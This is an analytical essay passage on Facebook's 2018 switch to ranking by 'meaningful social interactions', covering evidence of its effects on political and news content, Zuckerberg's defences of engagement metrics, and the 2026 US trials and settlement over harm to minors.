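A component of the ranking called downstream MSI raised a post in someone's feed if the software predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore appear near the top of your feed partly because your friends' friends were likely to respond to it after you reshared it. Even a perfect prediction of their responses would be weak evidence of whether you wanted to see the post.

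In early tests, reducing the boost for posts about civic matters and health helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. Facebook was already making such changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In a memo that April, she told colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was open to testing the idea, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

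Facebook had adopted MSI as a proxy for interactions that people found meaningful. By 2020 its staff had evidence that part of the metric was spreading falsehoods, but Zuckerberg required that any fix not noticeably lower MSI. A fix that stops posts people comment on and reshare could hardly meet that condition, because the metric counts even arguments about a false story as meaningful interaction. Unlike the weight on the angry reaction, the condition looks like the owner's choice rather than an oversight.

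Some points count in Zuckerberg's favor. The condition comes from Stepanov's account of a meeting, so the wording may not be Zuckerberg's own, and "material" leaves room for small losses. He had also accepted the fix for civic and health posts, where false information was most dangerous, and removing the boost everywhere would have reduced the reach of harmless posts too. But if he was worried about harmless posts, he would probably have asked what users thought of their feeds without the boost, and according to the memo he asked about MSI instead.

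### Evidence from outside the company

Outside researchers can't rerun 2018 with the old ranking, so they have mostly compared the periods before and after the change. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected the lists of public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and analysed a sample of what those pages and groups had posted since 2012. They used the years before the change to forecast what share of posts would have been political without it. The actual share was 15.5% higher than forecast in the first year after January 2018, and 22.1% higher over four years. These are relative figures, so a first-year share that would have been 16% became about 18.5%.

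The number of political posts hardly changed, so their share rose because there were fewer posts about everything else. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the new ranking filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, but their data cover what pages and groups published, not what Facebook showed people. More likely, pages published less non-political material, perhaps because fewer people were seeing it, which would fit Peretti's complaint. The forecast also can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of anything else that happened after January 2018, so the first-year figure is more reliable than the four-year one, which covers a pandemic and a presidential election.

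Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, had a better comparison because they followed local US parties on both Facebook and Twitter. In the autumn of 2018, engagement with the Republican pages jumped on Facebook but not on Twitter. In the first half of 2019, people shared local Republican parties' posts about 1.7 million times, twice as often as local Democratic parties' posts, even though the Democrats had posted more, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022).

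Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) reported that Meta called the finding "implausible". Meta argued that MSI had reduced public content such as parties' posts and that the pattern matched a divisive election season. The comparison with Twitter partly answers the point about the election, which also affected Twitter. The jump came more than half a year after the announcement, which is harder for the researchers to explain. Parties might have needed time to learn what worked after the change, or one party might simply have been getting better at Facebook. Reuning himself said that nobody could identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

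A third before-and-after study, *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2025), tracked American users' engagement with 1,231 popular news sites from 2017 to 2020. Engagement fell until the end of 2017 and then rose until early 2020. At the start of the rise, the gap between what liberals and conservatives read widened moderately and more of the engagement went to low-quality sites, though both trends then eased. People at either political extreme were also the most likely to comment on what they saw. This suggests a mechanism that doesn't depend on cynical publishers. If a feed gives comments more weight, everyone else sees more of what those people read.

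The same study found that the political gap widened again in 2020, by more than before, even though engagement was falling and Facebook had apparently reduced the weight on reshares. Fraxanet and colleagues suggest that comments may have become relatively more important, but note that the pandemic began at about that time and that causal claims are difficult.

*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) is the best evidence against the idea that anger increases engagement. It covers six million Facebook posts by 97 news organizations in six countries, including Poland and Spain. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than others, with no clear overall difference in shares. However, the posts date from 2020 to 2024, so they can't show which posts the 2018 weights favored. Bad news also differs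 from an attack, because a report of a fatal flood gives people less to argue about than a list of things white people are guilty of saying. The study does rule out the simple claim that any negative post by anyone does better on Facebook.

None of these outside studies assigned the new ranking at random, so they can make a causal explanation more or less plausible but can't establish it. The randomized experiments around the 2020 election showed that changing the ranking substantially changes what people see and do on the site (Michigan Public, 2023), but none of them recreated the 2018 switch. Facebook's own tests are probably still the best evidence of the switch's effect on users. Evidence of its effect on publishers and parties is limited mostly to their own testimony and the before-and-after studies.

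### What became of the goal

In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By September it had picked 11 countries where the feed would combine MSI with more video, which Zuckerberg had wanted people to watch less of. By early 2019, according to Metz, the staff responsible for ranking had decided that pursuing MSI no longer did much to increase the number of sessions. They were judging MSI by how often people opened the app, so meaningful interactions were not their only goal. This fits what Harris told the Senate about Facebook counting visits.

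In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom told the *Journal* that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The company's data scientists had reached much the same conclusion in 2019, and the change resembled the one Stepanov had proposed in 2020.

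The feed then moved away from news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 American news organizations with 21 non-news pages, such as those of sports leagues and restaurant chains. Reactions to news posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose. The two had moved roughly in parallel before 2021, so the comparison is stronger evidence that Facebook's changes caused the drop than a study of news pages alone would be. Meta announced the end of the policy in January 2025. Average reactions to a news post nearly doubled around then, from 633 to 1,193, but the gains went to low- and medium-quality outlets.

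## Zuckerberg's defence of his targets, 2018 to 2026

While Facebook's engineers were reworking the ranking, Zuckerberg defended it, first in public posts and later under oath. Some of his replies addressed the charge of greed, and others addressed Russell and Altman's charge, which is about the number the software optimizes and doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

### What he conceded in November 2018

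On 15 November 2018, ten months after he announced the switch to MSI, Zuckerberg published a long note on how Facebook polices content. VWS (2020), the Dutch health ministry, reproduced it in a release of its correspondence. Senator Coons later read out the note's sentence about sensationalist content. Zuckerberg conceded more in the next paragraph of the note, writing that wherever Facebook draws the line for what it allows, people engage more on average with posts that come close to it, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

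Zuckerberg said that nearly nude photos got more engagement than others, as did posts that were offensive but didn't meet Facebook's definition of hate speech. He also said people consistently told the company that clickbait and misinformation made its services worse, but engaged with them anyway.

Zuckerberg was himself acknowledging most of what critics say about the proxy. For a large class of posts, engagement rose as users' own opinion of them fell. He called this an "incentive problem" rather than a fault in the ranking, and noted that cable news and tabloids have it too. That's true, but tabloid editors were also chasing the biggest audience, so the comparison suggests that the problem comes from the target and existed before the software.

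His remedy was to train AI to recognize borderline posts and show them to fewer people the more sensational they were. Banning them would only move the line, and the same pattern would appear just inside the new one. For the remedy to work, the penalty has to outweigh the extra engagement. If a mild post scores 100 points and a provocative one 150, a 20% cut still leaves the provocative post ahead, with 120. It falls behind the mild post only if the cut is more than a third.

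The remedy also applies only to posts that come close to breaking a rule. BuzzFeed's list of things white people are guilty of saying probably didn't come close, and neither did most of the attacks that Polish parties were writing. Someone who wanted to start a quarrel could still get comments with a post that was well within the rules.

On a call with reporters that day, Zuckerberg said that "people are better judges of what they want to see than we are" (transcript, Facebook 2018). He planned to let users turn off the demotion if they wanted to see borderline posts. Users would state this preference in advance, and the software would follow it whatever they later clicked on. So in 2018 he was willing to let users' stated preferences override their behaviour, at least for borderline posts.

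### The reply to Haugen

Frances Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October 2021, and Zuckerberg answered that night in a Facebook post. Fortune (2021) reported that he dismissed the accusations entirely and wrote that he knew of no tech company that set out to make people "angry or depressed". *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*, published by GoLocalProv, quotes more of the post, including two arguments. He argued that Facebook had made the 2018 change knowing that people would spend less time on the site, which a company that put profit first would not do. He also argued that advertisers don't want their ads next to harmful or angry content, so pushing such content for money would be "deeply illogical".

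Facebook's staff feared losing users, so a company that put profit first might well have made the 2018 change too. Giving up some minutes this year to keep users next year is an ordinary business decision. The drop in time spent is good evidence that Facebook wasn't maximizing minutes at every moment, but it is consistent with either profit or users' wellbeing as the motive.

The argument about advertisers is better, and Facebook's experience with the "angry" emoji supports it, since users were just as active after the company cut the emoji's weight in the feed's ranking to zero. But even if an advertiser refuses to appear beside a quarrel, Facebook may still make money from the quarrel if it brings someone back to the app, where they see an ad beside the next holiday photo. Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Meta for nearly 15 years and is now suing it for discrimination, told Bansal (2026),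 in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*, that the "inherent tension" between reducing time spent and maximizing revenue rarely came up in public testimony but was very real in discussions of product strategy.

Zuckerberg was rebutting the claim that Facebook "deliberately" pushes anger. Russell never claimed that, and his argument is strongest if nobody intended the result. If Zuckerberg is right that anger is bad for business, that would clear him of greed, but it would also make Facebook a better example of objective misspecification, because a feed that rewarded angry reactions would have worked against its owner's interests too.

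### Whether Facebook stopped chasing time

The later defences come mostly from lawsuits. Thousands of plaintiffs, including families, school districts and states, have accused Meta of designing its products to hook minors, so much of the evidence is about Instagram rather than Facebook's feed.

In a deposition recorded in 2025 and played to a New Mexico jury in March 2026, Zuckerberg admitted that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals". He said the company had used other metrics since "sometime during 2017" (Lee 2026, *'That's not what we're trying to do'*). Yann LeCun had given about the same date for the change when he argued with Russell in 2019.

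Zuckerberg repeated the claim on 18 February 2026 while testifying in Los Angeles, where a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley was suing Meta and YouTube. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed him an email that set a goal of raising time spent by 12%. Reports differ on the timing. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Grilled On Usage Goals and Underage Users At California Trial*, dated the email to 2015 and the goal to 2016. *Mark Zuckerberg takes the stand in landmark trial over social media addiction* (Najib, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) dated the email to 2016 and spread the 12% over three years.

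Tech Emails, an archive of court exhibits, dates a Zuckerberg email on company goals for 2016 to 28 December 2015. If that is the same email, the *Journal* has the date right. The period the 12% covers is harder to establish and matters more, because 12% over three years is less than 4% a year. In either case, Zuckerberg's answer was that teams used to have such goals but "we don't do that anymore".

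Other documents from those years look worse but don't contradict him, because they fit a company that pursued time spent until 2017. Lanier produced some about increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg replied that he didn't remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago. In a separate trial in Oakland that August, state lawyers introduced a 2016 email that named "teen time spent" as the overall company goal for Instagram, according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*.

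The documents from after 2017 are a better test of Zuckerberg's defence. One from 2022 listed "milestones" for Instagram, in which average daily use would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. That 15% rise is larger than the old target, if the old target also covered three years. Zuckerberg denied that these were goals. He told the court that the increase was "something we expect to see" if the company did its job well, according to *Takeaways*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle for CNN.

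If the milestones were goals rather than forecasts, a team that fell short of one would change the product instead of revising the number. To know which they were, one would need to see whether anyone's bonus or any decision to launch a feature depended on them.

A second document that Duffy and colleagues describe is harder to explain. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that its short-video feature, Reels, had "driven time to all-time highs" and that his own "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Instagram launched Reels in 2020, so he wrote this well after the supposed change. Zuckerberg said he read it as an attempt to increase the value of the service and to measure progress against a competitor. But a stretch goal is something a person is trying to reach. Perhaps Mosseri set it for himself and never passed it on to his teams. Zuckerberg's statement to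 Congress that he didn't give the Instagram team goals for increasing time would then still be literally true.

Zuckerberg's claim, even if wholly true, covers only what managers ask of their teams, and the ranking software has a separate objective. A company can stop rewarding staff for the minutes people spend in the app and still rank posts by predicted comments, or judge changes by how often people open the app, as Facebook's staff did with MSI. Lanier showed the jury internal messages in which, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, insiders described the algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement". Zuckerberg disputed such descriptions. An employee's exasperated remark doesn't establish how the algorithm ranks posts, but dropping the time goals doesn't refute it, because time is only one kind of engagement.

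### Time spent as a proxy for value

Zuckerberg also defended time spent as a measure. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that he called it a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable. He said his "basic assumption" was that "if something is valuable, then people will do it more because it's useful". Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted to it. Zuckerberg said that could be true but that he didn't think it applied here.

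The assumption is reasonable, but it runs from value to use, and a proxy has to run the other way. Someone who sees use go up and concludes that the product has become more valuable is relying on this ratio:

P(use rises | the product became more valuable) / P(use rises | it did not)

If the ratio is large, more use is good evidence of more value. If habit or outrage raises use about as often as real improvements do, the ratio is close to 1 and more use is almost no evidence of value. Zuckerberg's assumption is about the numerator, how often real improvements raise use, while Lanier's question was about the denominator, how often habit or outrage does.

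Zuckerberg had supplied some evidence on the bottom himself in 2018, when he wrote that people engage more with borderline posts that they say they dislike. That year's surveys of Facebook's users pointed the same way. And in the X experiment with hostile political posts, a company watching only engagement would have missed the change in how people felt about the other party. (That was X, of course, and warmth towards the other party isn't the same thing as value to the user.)

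Average and total time also hide differences between users. In his opening statement Lanier said that Kaley's highest recorded use of Instagram was 16 hours in a day, as much as 24 average users at 40 minutes each. If time stands for value, that day counts as much as those 24 users' days combined, though most people would call it a disaster. In Meta's own survey of teenagers, which both sides cited in Oakland, one in five said they felt worse after using the apps and 41% felt positive, according to The Next Web. Total time includes minutes from both groups without distinguishing between them.

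There is still a good case for trusting behaviour over surveys. Most users never answer a survey, and those who do may give the answer they think they should. Behavioural data covers every post and costs nothing to collect. Time spent can also be compared across companies, which is why Mosseri wanted to use it. Facebook's history is also a reason to be wary of relying on surveys, because the MSI weights were partly based on one. People may value comments in general and still dislike the comments on a particular post.

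Somebody also has to decide which of a person's wants should count. When Lanier asked about photo filters that imitate plastic surgery, Zuckerberg said that denying them to users would have been "paternalistic". That objection is weaker for children than for adults. It is also weaker for the feed's ranking than for a filter, because users choose a filter themselves, while the company has to put posts in some order whether users ask for it or not.

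Zuckerberg's best defence is about the long term. He told the Los Angeles jury that he didn't care about the next quarter and that his "North Star" was delivering value and a positive experience. People who dislike a product should eventually leave it, so whether they still use it in five years should be a better measure of its value than the minutes they spend on it this week. That measure would certainly catch clickbait, but it wouldn't distinguish value from a habit that someone formed young and never managed to drop. Zuckerberg pointed out that teenagers bring in less than 1% of revenue, which is a fair reply to the claim that Meta hooks them for immediate profit but doesn't answer the states' lawyers in Oakland. They showed an internal study of long-term retention and said Meta had found that "the younger a kid is when they start using the app, the better".

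### Verdicts and a settlement

The cases were about minors, product design, and whether Meta had told the public the truth about the risks. None of the courts had to decide whether a feed is misaligned AI. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal before the Los Angeles verdict that nobody disputed Meta sought engagement. Kaley's lawyers also had to show that Meta had intentionally addicted users, and that this had harmed her, in ways the law recognizes.

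In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded Kaley $6 million. The New Mexico jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of its apps' harm to mental health and returned a verdict of $375 million. In August the judge in that case added $567 million, as Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports, for a total of $942 million.

The New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, came closest to ruling on the ranking. The state's attorney general had asked for changes to Meta's recommendation systems. Biedscheid found that the platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in a youth mental health crisis, but he declined to order changes to the algorithms. According to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), he thought such an order could conflict with the First Amendment and with Section 230, the US law that protects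 platforms from most liability for what their users post. Meta said it would appeal.

The Oakland trial opened on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and Zuckerberg, who had been due to testify, never did (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). So the states' lawyers never questioned him before a jury about the documents they had introduced.

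News reports put the settlement at $12 billion to $18 billion, depending on what they count. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed part at about $12 billion. Roughly $5 billion more depends on whether Meta's rivals accept similar restrictions and payments, for a maximum of $17.1 billion. A separate agreement with Texas for more than $1 billion raises that maximum to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta will pay over ten years, so even the full amount averages about $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

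Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge pressed lawyers on the deal's details at a hearing before approving it for the 29 states in her case. The deal doesn't settle the separate claims of individuals and school districts.

Meta's settlement sets a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 and blocks them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. These users can also choose a non-personalized feed. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes it as a feed without the algorithmic targeting meant to keep them "endlessly scrolling".

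The two-hour limit restricts how long a teenager can use the ranked feed, but it doesn't change what the ranking rewards during that time. The optional feed does replace the objective, but only for teenagers who turn it on. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, complained to Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parents and leaves in place "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms". The default probably matters a great deal. In the 2020 election experiments, researchers switched some adults to a chronological feed without requiring them to find the setting, and those adults spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram than those who kept the ranked feed.
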